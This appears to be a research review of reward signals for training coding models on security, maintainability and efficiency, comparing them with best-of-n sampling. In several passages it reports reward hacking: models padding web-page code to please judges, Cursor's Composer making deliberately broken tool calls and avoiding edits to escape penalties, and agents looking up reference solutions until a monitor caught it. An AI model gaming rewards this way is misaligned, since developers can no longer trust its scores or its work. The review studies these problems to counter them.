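Correctness was higher than in the untrained model and at most 2.4 points lower than with training on tests alone. So, at least on these tasks, the loss of secure database queries under test-based rewards could be avoided while giving up almost no correctness. The smallest model gave up more on the other security tasks, where its correctness was 58.5% with REAL and 73.2% with tests alone. Imitation also beat REAL there on the combined measure.

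In the training runs, the model learned to write safe database queries before it learned to write correct ones, which helps explain why the trade-off was small. A safe query follows the same pattern every time, but a correct one has to match the task. Qualities that depend on repeating a pattern are probably the easiest to add to a reward.

Robeyns and Aitchison's reward is also a sum, with weights of 0.2 for format, 0.3 for tests and 0.5 for quality. By their formula, a well-formatted program with no warnings that fails every test scores 0.70, while a working program with one medium-severity warning scores only 0.64. They trained with GRPO on 200 Python problems that another model had written for this training, because standard benchmark problems were too simple to show differences in quality.

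| Model | Quality score without → with quality reward | Share of tests passed without → with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but OLMo, the smallest model, lost almost 9 points on correctness. When the reward is a sum that gives tests a low weight, a model can raise its reward by trading correctness for quality. With so few problems, chance may explain part of OLMo's loss and part of Qwen's 12-point gain.

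In a smaller pilot, *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) used PPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward was a weighted sum of a function score (0.6) and a security score (0.4), with security measured by the Python analyzer Bandit. The function score gives partial credit to a program that parses, runs or prints something, so a program that prints a wrong answer but triggers no Bandit warnings earns 0.76.

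On 20 test problems, the best version wrote valid Python 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a version trained only by imitation. The best version passed at least one test on only one problem, and the imitation version passed no tests. Bandit reported no issues in any program, even though 40% to 85% of the programs, depending on the version, were not valid Python. Every program therefore received the same security score, so the pilot provides no evidence on whether rewarding security works. Sijwali and Saha call for a much larger test.

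### A learned vulnerability detector

SecCoderX replaces the analyzer with a trained model. Its developers argue that conventional analyzers cover too few weaknesses and languages, that thorough ones such as CodeQL are too slow for training, and that many need complete programs that compile. Robeyns and Aitchison's lighter Python tools take under a second, which is consistent with this argument.

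SecCoderX first trains its detector, an eight-billion-parameter model, to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations of known vulnerabilities, and then uses reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict. The coding tasks come from the same kind of data. Given vulnerable code, Gemini 2.5 Pro generates ideas for projects where such code might occur and writes tasks likely to provoke the same mistake. Each task therefore comes with a named weakness, and the detector only has to look for that one.

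On four sets of vulnerable and safe code, the detector found 81% of the vulnerabilities on average, but only 59% of its warnings were correct. F1, the usual way to combine these two measures, was 67.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3%. That is a weak result if about half of the samples are vulnerable, because flagging everything would then give an F1 of 66.7%. The detector is more selective than that, but it still penalizes a lot of safe code when used as a reward.

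Even so, it improved the models somewhat. The team trained three models with GRPO and tested them on two outside security benchmarks. Its main measure, the effective safety rate, credits a secure program in proportion to how well it works. This rate rose from 32.5% to 35.8% for the largest Qwen model, from 28.4% to 31.9% for a smaller one, and from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama. The "approximately 10%" in the paper's summary is a relative gain, equal to about 2 to 3.5 percentage points.

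Two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered this rate for all three models because the models' code worked less often. SecCoderX raised correctness on two general coding benchmarks by 2 to 5 points when models had one attempt per problem. Its results were weaker on CWEval, the security benchmark that checks function with real tests. Functional correctness there fell by 4.1 and 2.6 points for the Qwen models and rose by 2.4 for CodeLlama, whose effective safety rate fell slightly. On the other security benchmark, a language model judged whether the code worked.

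The team also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Removing the security term lowered the effective safety rate by 2.6 points, so most of the gain for the largest model came from the detector. Removing the similarity term lowered function by 5.6 points but raised security by 2 points, and the effective safety rate rose slightly. The similarity term, which keeps programs close to the originals, evidently also prevents some security fixes.

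### Did an independent measure confirm the gains?

A model trained to satisfy a detector will nearly always score better on that detector. Stronger evidence of improvement comes from a measure not used in training, and from checking that other qualities didn't get worse.

| System | How the team measured the gain | Were untargeted qualities measured? |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | With the detectors that supplied the reward | No |
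| Robeyns and Aitchison | With their own score, and with people who compared programs blind | No, one score combines four qualities |
| SecureCodeRL | With Bandit, which found nothing to report | No |
| SecCoderX | On two outside security benchmarks | General correctness, but no other quality |
| Chambon and colleagues | By running time on new problems, including a second benchmark | No |

REAL has the largest gains, but they are the least well confirmed. On the mixed security tasks, the model trained to imitate safe solutions passed REAL's detector only 51% of the time, which raises doubts about the detector. The model may have learned the solutions badly, or the detector may flag code that the people who wrote those solutions considered safe.

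Yao and colleagues also compared the detector with security tests, using each in turn as the quality part of the reward. On the mixed tasks, the model trained with the detector wrote programs that were both correct and secure 61.6% of the time, against 31.7% for the model trained with the tests. But the detector also graded security, which gave the model trained with it an advantage. That model's programs were also more often correct, 75.6% against 63.4%, and this difference doesn't depend on how security was graded.

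The blind comparison by Robeyns and Aitchison is better evidence, since people preferred the quality-rewarded code in nearly four out of five pairs. But all the programs came from Qwen, the model whose correctness had also improved most, so some people may have preferred a program because it was more likely to work. The improvements in the paper's example are real but small: type annotations, no unused import and simpler handling of empty input.

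The evidence is strongest for speed, because running time is close to what users want. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems, CWM trained with a speed reward beat the version trained with ordinary test-based rewards in up to 83% of comparisons. Contest code often becomes faster through tricks that make it harder to read, and the study's benchmarks can't show whether that happened.

A reward that covers more properties isn't necessarily evaluated on all of them. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* uses a reward that combines syntax, tests, style, security and robot simulator runs. Its abstract reports a gain of 19 percentage points in correctness and 51% fewer failed robot programs, but gives no figures for style or security.

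All of these experiments used short, self-contained tasks, and none trained an agent to change a real repository. A short program has no shared function to reuse and no other customer's folder to protect, so Patch A's main design fault and main security fault could not have occurred.

### Qualities without a usable signal

REAL's maintainability reward is a type checker. Robeyns and Aitchison's reward checks more properties, including complexity, unused code, overlong files and missing descriptions. Both rewards measure the form of the code and, like SWE-NFI's rules, can't measure whether a description is useful.

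No automatic signal measures whether a change belongs where the agent put it or whether the structure will suit the next feature. Duplication can be partly measured, because a tool could compare a patch with the rest of the repository and penalize Patch A for its pasted layout code. But an agent could learn to avoid the penalty by rewriting the copy until the tool no longer detected it, which would leave the company with two versions that are even harder to keep consistent.

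A usable signal for robustness exists only for certain code patterns, such as an error handler that does nothing. Testing how a program behaves when a disk fails or thousands of requests arrive requires simulating those conditions, and someone has to build the simulation for each kind of task.

Security tools have a similar limit when the rules are specific to the application. A detector can identify a file name that comes from outside, but it can't enforce a rule that accountants may read every customer's invoices and sales staff may not, unless somebody has written that rule in a form it can check. None of these systems was designed to reward ease of use.

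## Can rubrics, reviewers and users supply the missing reward?

A reader has to judge whether a description is useful or a change is in the right place. In training, that reader can be a language model with a list of criteria, a model that has learned from developers' past choices, or a person who uses the agent. Several companies now train on such judgments. Most of their published experiments measured whether agents completed more tasks, but very few measured whether the code became more secure or easier to maintain.

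### How a rubric becomes a number

A rubric breaks one large judgment into small questions. *CODESKILL* (2026), which trains a model to write reusable "skills" for a coding agent, has a judge model answer a list of yes-or-no questions. The reward is the fraction of questions satisfied, so a quality counts in proportion to how many questions concern it.

Suppose a rubric for the invoice download has eight questions about what the download does, one about whether the patch reuses the existing layout code, and one about whether requests stay inside the customer's folder. Patch B satisfies all ten and gets 1.0. Patch A fails the last two and gets 0.8, so this reward separates two patches that the tests could not. But if somebody adds ten more questions about what the download does, Patch A's score rises to 0.9 and the weight on security halves, even if nobody intended that.

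Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's questions by hand, which is far too slow for a large training set, so some teams use a model instead. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a model writes one criterion at a time, looking for the one that best separates the attempts under comparison. This avoids criteria that every attempt meets, which would provide no training signal. But if every attempt pastes in the layout code, a criterion about duplication wouldn't separate them either, so the model is unlikely to write one.

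Another option is to derive the criteria from the project. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites Agentic Rubrics, a system that scores patches this way without running tests. Such a system could produce a criterion like "uses the shared layout function", which depends on what the repository already contains.

### Judges for web pages

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tested rubrics on web pages, which can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click. A judge model received each page's source code and screenshots and scored the page from 0 to 10 on every item of a checklist. The checklists averaged 25.9 items, about 38% of which concerned function. The rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical matters.

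The team compared the scores with human judgments of pages that eight models produced for 671 tasks. The reported correlations imply that one judge model put 24 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the same order as people did, and the other put 25. But on individual pairs of pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties probably explain part of this low agreement, since random choices between two options would agree about half the time.

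The second result matters more for training because GRPO compares a handful of attempts at one task, too few for a judge's errors to average out as they can over 671 tasks. The judge that ranked the models better was worse at judging individual pages, so ranking models well is a poor reason to choose a judge as a reward.

The team used judges of this kind in reinforcement learning so that the reward would capture more of what people want. The models learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly long and bloated styling code and scripts. Kadam also cites research showing that model judges in general are biased by length.

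The team's remedy was an *interactive judge*, which works in three steps:

1. A model reads the page and the checklist and plans a full list of actions, such as clicks, scrolling and filling in forms.
2. A real browser carries out the actions and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the checklist.

Reinforcement learning with this judge produced better pages than with the static judges, and code length stayed stable. The team also had a model produce four pages per task and trained it to imitate the ones the judge preferred. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, but this is weaker evidence because the same type of judge produces that rating, and repeating parts of the process moved ratings by up to 30 points. The published comparison doesn't include a model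 trained on randomly chosen pages, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

Padding has little effect on the interactive judge's score, which depends mostly on how the page behaves. For the same reason, interactive judging would do little for maintainability. Clicking through the invoice site would not show whether the code uses a shared layout function or pasted copies. A judge of maintainability therefore has to read the source, where padding and persuasive comments can influence its score.

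Written instructions may help somewhat. *RM-OPD* (2026) tells its judge not to accept a comment claiming the code is secure as evidence, and not to give credit for extra lines. The judge must first identify the quality the task asks about, such as readability or security. Most GitHub issues mention neither, and in those cases the instructions favor correctness again.

It also helps to evaluate a model with a judge that wasn't used to train it, because this makes it harder for the model to score well by learning one judge's preferences. *BoT-GRPO* trained on scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluated with Claude Opus 4.6, although two models from the same company may share some preferences. For comparisons between pages, the evaluating judge saw only the rendered results.

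### An agent that inspects a whole code base

The Qwen Team used a second agent to judge entire projects that a coding agent had built from a description. The judge turns the description into a checklist, inspects the project, runs its own tests and gives an overall score. The team checked these scores against the results of the original project's tests on 104 tasks, with up to four versions of each project.

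Early versions of the judge made mistakes that a careless human reviewer might make. The judge often read the code without running it, or wrote tests too simple to expose a bug. It checked functions one by one and missed that the project as a whole would not start. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, ran the tests the first agent had written, or dismissed a failed test as acceptable behavior.

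The team rewrote the judge's instructions to prevent each mistake. Between the first and fourth revisions, the share of tasks on which the judge picked the best version rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth revision added long lists of forbidden commands, and the share fell to 59.6%, apparently because the model could follow only a limited number of rules at once. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the share reached 70.4% under the fourth revision.

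The judge's effect on training was modest. A model that imitated 9,139 projects chosen by the judge scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one that imitated a random sample of the same size. Training on all 19,050 projects without the judge helped more, raising the score to 24.8.

The team describes the overall score as a measure of "holistic code quality" but selected the judge that best predicted test results, so the experiment is less relevant to non-functional requirements than that description suggests. A judge that marked down a working but tangled project would have looked less accurate. The experiment shows that a model can partly replace tests where none exist, but not whether it can assess what tests omit. The team lists a reward that distinguishes fixing the underlying cause from hiding the symptom as future work.

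### Learning from preferences between two versions

People often find it easier to decide which of two patches is better than to give either one a score. A *reward model* learns from such choices and then gives any new piece of code a number. In the usual method, two scores imply a probability:

probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 73%. If it scores three points higher, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

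Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, found many of these choices in the history of GitHub projects. They looked for single-file changes that developers had made for one purpose, such as making the code more readable, and treated the new version as preferred to the old one. A language model then wrote a request that the code could have answered. The training set also includes pairs from sources such as programming contests and deliberately inserted bugs, for a total of more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages. Users of the reward model can name the quality it should score.

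The table shows how often several reward models chose the better version in new pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis, 8 billion | 91.8% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Themis, 8 billion, trained only on correctness pairs | 90.3% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
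| Athene-RM-70B, the best earlier model on average | 87.7% | 75.5% | 78.3% |

In the third row, a reward model trained only to recognize working code did so nearly as well as the full model, but it was not much better than chance at telling which code was more readable. Learning to judge correctness evidently does not teach a model to judge readability, so a reward model needs examples of both.

The 87.6% probably overstates how well Themis would judge maintainability in a real repository. More than 90% of the maintainability test pairs came from commits found by the same method as the training pairs, though from other repositories and later years. These pairs mostly contain style improvements. Each change also affects only one file, so the model can't learn from them to detect that another file already contains the same function, which is the maintainability fault in Patch A.

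Preferences also differ between people, as the rejected human patches in METR's study suggest. A reward model trained on thousands of projects learns something like an average taste, which may conflict with a particular project's conventions. Naming the quality in the prompt tells the model what to judge but not whose standard to apply. The Qwen Team found that good rubrics made human evaluators of web pages agree more often, so writing down the standard may reduce this disagreement.

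Paul and colleagues did not use Themis to train a coding model, and no published experiment seems to have used it as a reward for readability and then measured readability independently. They tested Themis on pairs of programs altered to fool a judge, and its largest version picked the correct program 81% to 83% of the time. The programs in each pair differed in correctness, so the result doesn't show how easily a coding model could fake readability.

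High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the pass rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that made training collapse was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones overall, and its confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the other. Picking the best attempt only requires that it gets the top score, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts.

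SWE-RM, the resulting reward model, raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3 points more than training with tests did. But it learned from attempts labeled by whether they passed tests. Patch A and Patch B would both be positive examples, so a reward model of this type inherits the tests' omissions even though it runs no tests.

### Users as a source of reward

Users rarely score an agent's work, but their next message often shows what they thought of it. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its company. A judge model labeled each reply as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the assistant's previous work. "No, revert it" is negative, and so is rephrasing the same request. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

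The team then trained a model to make work that users had approved more likely and work they had rejected less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. They trained it to imitate neutral work as usual. They trained the comparison model to imitate all the work, regardless of the user's reaction.

User feedback improved results on all five benchmarks. The largest gain was 13.3 points, from 14.8% to 28.1%, on the private benchmark Aone-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. On a benchmark that tests how well an agent follows standing instructions, it rose from 62.3% to 67.4%, but a much simpler method that gave slightly more weight to approved work reached 67.0%. None of these scores measures whether the code was secure or maintainable.

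The complaints were mostly about function. Errors in carrying out the task made up 56.6% of them and misunderstandings 21.1%. The remaining categories were omissions, unrequested actions, inefficiency and poor communication, and no category covered security or maintainability.

Some users did complain about design. One engineer asked why the assistant had bypassed an existing method, adding "I wrote it specifically for this". The judge classified this as an unrequested action, but the fault is duplication, as with Patch A's pasted layout code. The label was negative, so training would discourage the duplication whatever the category. This signal depends on the user reading the code and remembering what else is in the project.

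Cursor trains its Composer model on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks for regressions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the code base 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster.

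Composer also found ways around this reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users notice, but the researchers receive most feedback within an hour of an edit. A developer who accepts Patch A sees that the download works and keeps the patch, so it counts as a success in training.

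Users' judgment is least reliable on security. Kadam cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A reward based on user satisfaction could therefore encourage insecure code that looks finished.

Cursor could wait longer before counting an edit as kept. Surviving six months of further development is better evidence of quality than surviving an hour. But code can also survive because developers are afraid to change it, and a model that is updated every few hours would have changed many times before the feedback arrived.

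### What developers disclose about their models

Companies say they use several signals besides tests, including users' reactions. Besides the rewards for coding style described earlier, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions rewards for communication and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also lists succinctness and adherence to software engineering principles, alongside correctness, as factors in the reward.

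One weakness of these rewards is that a style fault may affect only a few lines in an attempt of several hundred thousand tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a way to aim feedback at a single step. Suppose the agent pastes in the invoice layout code halfway through an attempt. The training system inserts a hint at that point, such as "the project already has a function for this", and calculates how the hint changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. The hint makes the model more likely to call the function and less likely to paste the code. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward those with it, for that step only.

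Cursor used the method for coding style and communication, among other behaviors, but published no separate measurement of its effect. The method shows the model where it went wrong, but something still has to detect the fault and write the hint, and the quality of that judgment limits how well the method can work.

The KwaiKAT Team at the Chinese company Kuaishou describes a different way to divide the reward between tests and a judge model in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). In reinforcement learning, passing all the tests has the largest weight. The judge model adds a score for how the agent worked, such as whether it reproduced the bug first and tested the repair afterwards. The published criteria for this judge don't include whether the finished code is maintainable.

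The team scores code quality earlier, when it selects attempts for the model to imitate. The criteria include how small the patch is and whether it follows the repository's conventions. The team also removes or gives less weight to attempts that passed the tests through shortcuts. This is probably the safer place to use an unreliable quality score, because the model imitates a fixed set of examples and can't keep adjusting its code to raise the score.

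The team also had to train the judge, because an ordinary model did not apply the rubric strictly. People marked the faults in past attempts, and the judge's reward was the share of these faults it found, minus a penalty λ for each fault it invented. A judge that found three of four real faults and invented one would get 0.75 − λ. Without the penalty, the judge could maximize its reward by reporting every possible fault.

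Cosine, which sells a coding agent, comes closest to rewarding maintainability directly. Its *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes penalties for needless complexity, duplicated functions, dead code and departures from a project's conventions, even when a patch passes its tests. The grading takes the surrounding code into account, so it could in principle catch Patch A's pasted code.

Cosine reports that its model scored 5.6 percentage points higher than Kimi K2.6, the model Cosine started from, on a benchmark called Slop-Bench. The company calls this a gain of about 28%, which means Kimi K2.6 scored about 20%. The comparison covers all of Cosine's training, so the penalties may account for only part of the gain, and the company has an interest in the result.

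Other recent training still relies on tests alone. In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks with no reward for quality.

### Does the verifier have to change as the model improves?

Composer's broken commands and the padded web pages support the Qwen Team's main argument that no fixed reward stays reliable. As a model improves, it finds more ways to score well without doing what people want, so developers have to keep revising the verifier during training.

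The team's best evidence comes from repository tasks graded by tests. During training, some agents looked up the original developers' solution online or used other shortcuts. The team added a monitor that searched each attempt for suspicious actions and reduced the reward when it found any. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent checked new attempts for shortcuts the monitor had missed, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list.

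With the better verifier, the share of tasks that a model solved with a suspicious action fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, on average over three versions of SWE-bench, and the share it solved without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a company that looked only at this score would have concluded that the better verifier had made the model worse.

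These figures come from the same monitor that shaped the training, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts it didn't detect. Still, the approach is well suited to catching this kind of gaming, because looking up a solution leaves a record that a reviewer can find.

Bad design leaves no such record. To revise a judge of maintainability, developers need a better measure to show where it goes wrong, and neither tests nor users' immediate reactions can provide one. Experienced maintainers could, and they wouldn't have to review all 256,000 attempts in the earlier example. Reviewing 300 attempts after each of the five training rounds, at ten minutes per attempt, would take 250 hours. Having two maintainers review each attempt would take 500 hours, but it would also show how often they disagree, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

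## Do the gains hold up, and could they be had without training?

The experiments with quality rewards mostly compared a trained model with the same model before training, or with one trained differently. A developer could instead skip the training, ask the model for several programs and keep the cleanest. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of how to improve generated code, then compared this simpler method with published techniques.

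### What the studies measured

Researchers reported an improvement in the targeted quality in 76% of the 737 results that Kadam extracted from the studies. But for nearly three in ten of these improvements, they did not report the effect on correctness, and for another quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower.

Only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than their target, including 15 of the 124 that trained a model. A company that adopts one of these techniques to reduce vulnerabilities therefore usually can't tell from the research whether its code will also become slower or harder to change.

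The 76% figure is probably too high, since researchers seldom publish techniques that failed. It is also approximate, because Claude models selected the studies and extracted the results, and a second person who checked a sample disagreed with about one in five of the recorded effects. Kadam puts the share between 55% and 82% after allowing for such errors.

### Why equal budgets matter

Many techniques call the model several times for each task, for example to write a program and then repeatedly criticize and rewrite it. Comparing the result with that of a single call measures the effect of the extra computation as well as the effect of the technique's idea.

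Suppose half of a model's programs have no security warnings, and a technique that uses four model calls raises this to 75%. The same four calls could do better without the technique. If the model wrote four independent programs, at least one would have no warnings 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of the time, and an analyzer could pick it out.

Best-of-n sampling draws *n* programs and keeps the one that a ranker scores highest. Kadam's ranker first removes programs that fail the example tests in the task description, then picks the one with the lowest warning count from three analyzers, with serious warnings weighted more heavily. It does not use the hidden tests that determine whether the program is correct.

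### Ten techniques on four models

The comparison covered ten techniques, which were best-of-n sampling, six that change the prompt or revise the code, and three that fine-tune the model. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters. Only the Gemma models could be fine-tuned. Each technique had a limit of 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task, and techniques that need only one call used the rest for best-of-n sampling with the same ranker.

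The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5. Issues are maintainability problems per 1,000 lines, as counted by the analyzer SonarQube. Cognitive complexity measures branching and gives extra weight to nested branches. The last column is the share of programs on the benchmark CWEval that both worked and withstood attacks.

| Technique (four calls, except the first row) | Issues | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score, 1–5 | Working and secure |
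|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 21.4 | 7.68 | 4.30 | 74.9% |
| Instruction to write high-quality code | 20.0 | 7.53 | 4.42 | 66.9% |
| Plan before coding | 18.7 | 7.32 | 4.59 | 74.3% |
| Analyzer loop | 7.8 | 7.75 | 4.53 | 79.9% |
| Self-criticism and revision | 20.5 | 7.54 | 4.31 | 71.7% |
| Separate reviewer | 17.8 | 7.01 | 4.47 | 73.2% |
| Retrieved style guides and secure examples | 17.3 | 7.66 | 4.52 | 74.8% |
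| Best-of-four sampling | 15.3 | 7.26 | 4.73 | 78.2% |

Every technique produced fewer issues than a single call, but only the analyzer loop produced fewer than best-of-four sampling. Self-criticism removed about one issue per 1,000 lines, while sampling removed six with the same number of calls.

SonarQube's count favors sampling, because it includes reports from the analyzers that the ranker uses. Kadam therefore gives more weight to measures the ranker doesn't use: complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks based on real attacks. Over the four models, that makes 16 comparisons for each technique. None of the six prompting and revision techniques was clearly better than best-of-four sampling in more than three of them, and each was clearly worse in at least four. ("Clearly" here means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.)

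The comparison slightly favored sampling. The call budget was an upper limit, and the techniques that revise code often stopped early, using about 60% of their calls on average. Kadam also matched calls rather than tokens. The general result still holds at eight and sixteen calls, where the analyzer loop was almost the only one of the six to leave fewer issues than sampling.

### Asking for quality

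With a single call and no ranker, an instruction to write high-quality code raised the analyzer's count by 4.0 to 7.1 issues per 1,000 lines on all four models. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so each contained more issues in total. Complexity hardly changed.

This seems to contradict the *SlopCodeBench* experiment, in which a list of patterns to avoid cut the erosion of GPT 5.5's code by more than half. The results probably differ because that list named particular faults, whereas Kadam's instruction named the quality to aim for. Every task in the maintainability benchmarks also already included a request for that quality, so Kadam's experiment tested the effect of repeating it. The experiment gives little reason to expect much from "write maintainable code", but it doesn't show that a precise rule is useless.

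### Loops that act on an analyzer's warnings

In the analyzer loop, the model receives up to three warnings per round and revises its program. The harness keeps a revision only if it has fewer warnings and still passes the example tests. For every model, the loop removed more than 60% of the issues found after a single call, and a similar share of the security issues.

The other measures did not improve as much. The loop's code was about as complex as the code from best-of-four sampling, and the judge rated it lower on all four models. On three of the four, the judge still rated it higher than code from a single call. The loop fixed what the analyzers reported, but a reader would probably prefer the program from best-of-four sampling.

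The loop can also break working code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks in real repositories, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of tasks in a single run and 66.2% with the loop. The other models in the main comparison showed no clear loss on DeepSWE.

### A reward for tests and analyzers together

In the technique closest to the reward experiments, Kadam trained the two Gemma models with GRPO. A program earned the reward only if it passed its tests and had no analyzer warnings, which is a constraint of the kind described earlier. The trained and untrained models both used best-of-four sampling, so any difference between them comes from the training. Each cell below shows the untrained model's result with a single call, then its result with best-of-four sampling, then the trained model's result with best-of-four sampling.

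| Measure | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 → 19.2 → 12.9 | 28.9 → 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Programs with a security issue | 44.8% → 35.6% → 27.7% | 48.7% → 38.3% → 28.9% |
| Cognitive complexity | 9.8 → 8.9 → 8.4 | 9.7 → 9.9 → 9.4 |
| Judge's score, 1–5 | 3.74 → 4.48 → 4.51 | 3.96 → 4.27 → 4.44 |
| Working and secure, CWEval | 49.5% → 55.4% → 56.2% | 47.3% → 50.4% → 53.2% |
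| Working and secure, *BaxBench* | 33.0% → 40.1% → 38.2% | 30.2% → 37.1% → 38.5% |
| Correct, HumanEval+ | 96.1% → 94.0% → 88.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% → 92.9% |
| Correct, recent programming contests | 27.7% → 29.1% → 28.1% | 23.0% → 24.1% → 22.8% |

Training removed about a third of the maintainability issues that remained after sampling. Of the eight comparisons between the trained model and sampling alone on the four independent measures (rows three to six), only the judge's score for the smaller model shows a clear difference. Human raters saw no clear difference.

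The effect on correctness depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short problems, the trained 31B model did 5.7 points worse than the untrained one with the same sampling, and the trained 26B model did 6.5 points better. The larger model started at 96%, so it had little room to improve. The problems are also old enough that both models have probably seen them. On contests held after the models were trained, the reward made no clear difference, although Kadam could not have detected a loss of less than about six points.

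Sampling has a similar weakness. Both Gemma models did worse on the hidden tests of HumanEval+ as the number of samples grew. Among programs that pass the example tests, the ranker ranks those with fewer warnings higher, but some of these programs have errors that the example tests don't catch.

### Sixty-six published techniques

Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, choosing the most cited ones and recent ones with large reported gains. One, CodeChain, clearly beat best-of-n sampling on the main measure of the quality it targets. Twenty-two were clearly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two clear wins, so CodeChain's result is weak evidence that it beats best-of-n sampling.

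Security techniques often improved only the easier measure to satisfy. Of the 29 tested, 23 led to fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than sampling did, but only 6 produced more code that was both working and secure. All 22 efficiency techniques shortened running time compared with a single call, but only 9 improved a steadier measure based on the number of processor instructions.

However, the comparison favors best-of-n sampling, which used about four calls per task, while nine of the ten trained models used about one. Seven of the ten improved every measure of their target compared with a single call, three did compared with the best of two calls, and none did compared with the best of four. These counts ignore margins of error, but they suggest that this kind of training helps about as much as one extra attempt.

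SecCoderX, the system with a learned vulnerability detector, was among the 66 techniques compared. Kadam had to retrain such systems on a new model, so a weak result may be partly due to the retraining. Before the comparison, 52 of the techniques could be checked against a published number, and 48 of those came within 5% of it.

Most of the tasks were short Python programs. For agents in real repositories, Kadam measured how the techniques affect correctness but not maintainability. Best-of-four sampling might work less well in repositories, since each sample is a complete attempt that can take a hundred steps. The flaws that matter may also be in how a patch fits the rest of the project. The human raters were Kadam and coworkers, who did not know which technique had produced a program but might have recognized its style.

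### Will more capable models solve the problem?

Some of the strongest evidence against training for quality is Kadam's finding that more capable models write cleaner and safer code without being asked. Across the thirteen models, success on contest problems correlated at −0.96 with the number of maintainability issues and at 0.95 with the share of CWEval programs that both worked and were secure. If this continues, a company could get better code just by waiting for the next model.

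Efficiency did not follow the pattern on short programs, where its correlation with capability was at most 0.22. The correlation was at least 0.95 in repository tasks with explicit instructions to make code faster. Stronger models can evidently write fast code but don't do so by default, as one would expect when speed is part of neither the request nor the reward.

Some of the improvement may come from better training examples and rewards for style, the kind of training that would be unnecessary if this argument were right. The repository correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the thirteen models solved 10% to 18% of the DeepSWE tasks and the other ten solved 55% to 77%. Two groups that far apart can produce a high correlation even if there is no pattern within either group.

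Newer models have improved, but the remaining problem isn't small. Frontier agents still write working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's code is more eroded than GPT 5.5's. Waiting for better models seems reasonable for padding and common style faults, but not for security.

### Are checks at deployment enough?

A company doesn't have to care how often an agent writes bad patches if it can stop them before release. It can require each patch to pass an analyzer and tests for known attacks, and have a person review it. Used as a release check, the security scenario for the invoice download would block Patch A whether or not the agent had been trained to avoid the flaw. The same checks also work on code from any other model the company switches to and from its human developers.

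There is some evidence that this works. At the company He and colleagues studied, output per engineer almost doubled, while the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Kadam's results for sampling and the analyzer loop also support this, since both methods improve code without access to the model's weights.

Each check misses many problems. Kadam cites a study in which the analyzer CodeQL found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java programs. In another, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions a model made to satisfy CodeQL, so passing the analyzer was not a good sign that people would accept the code.

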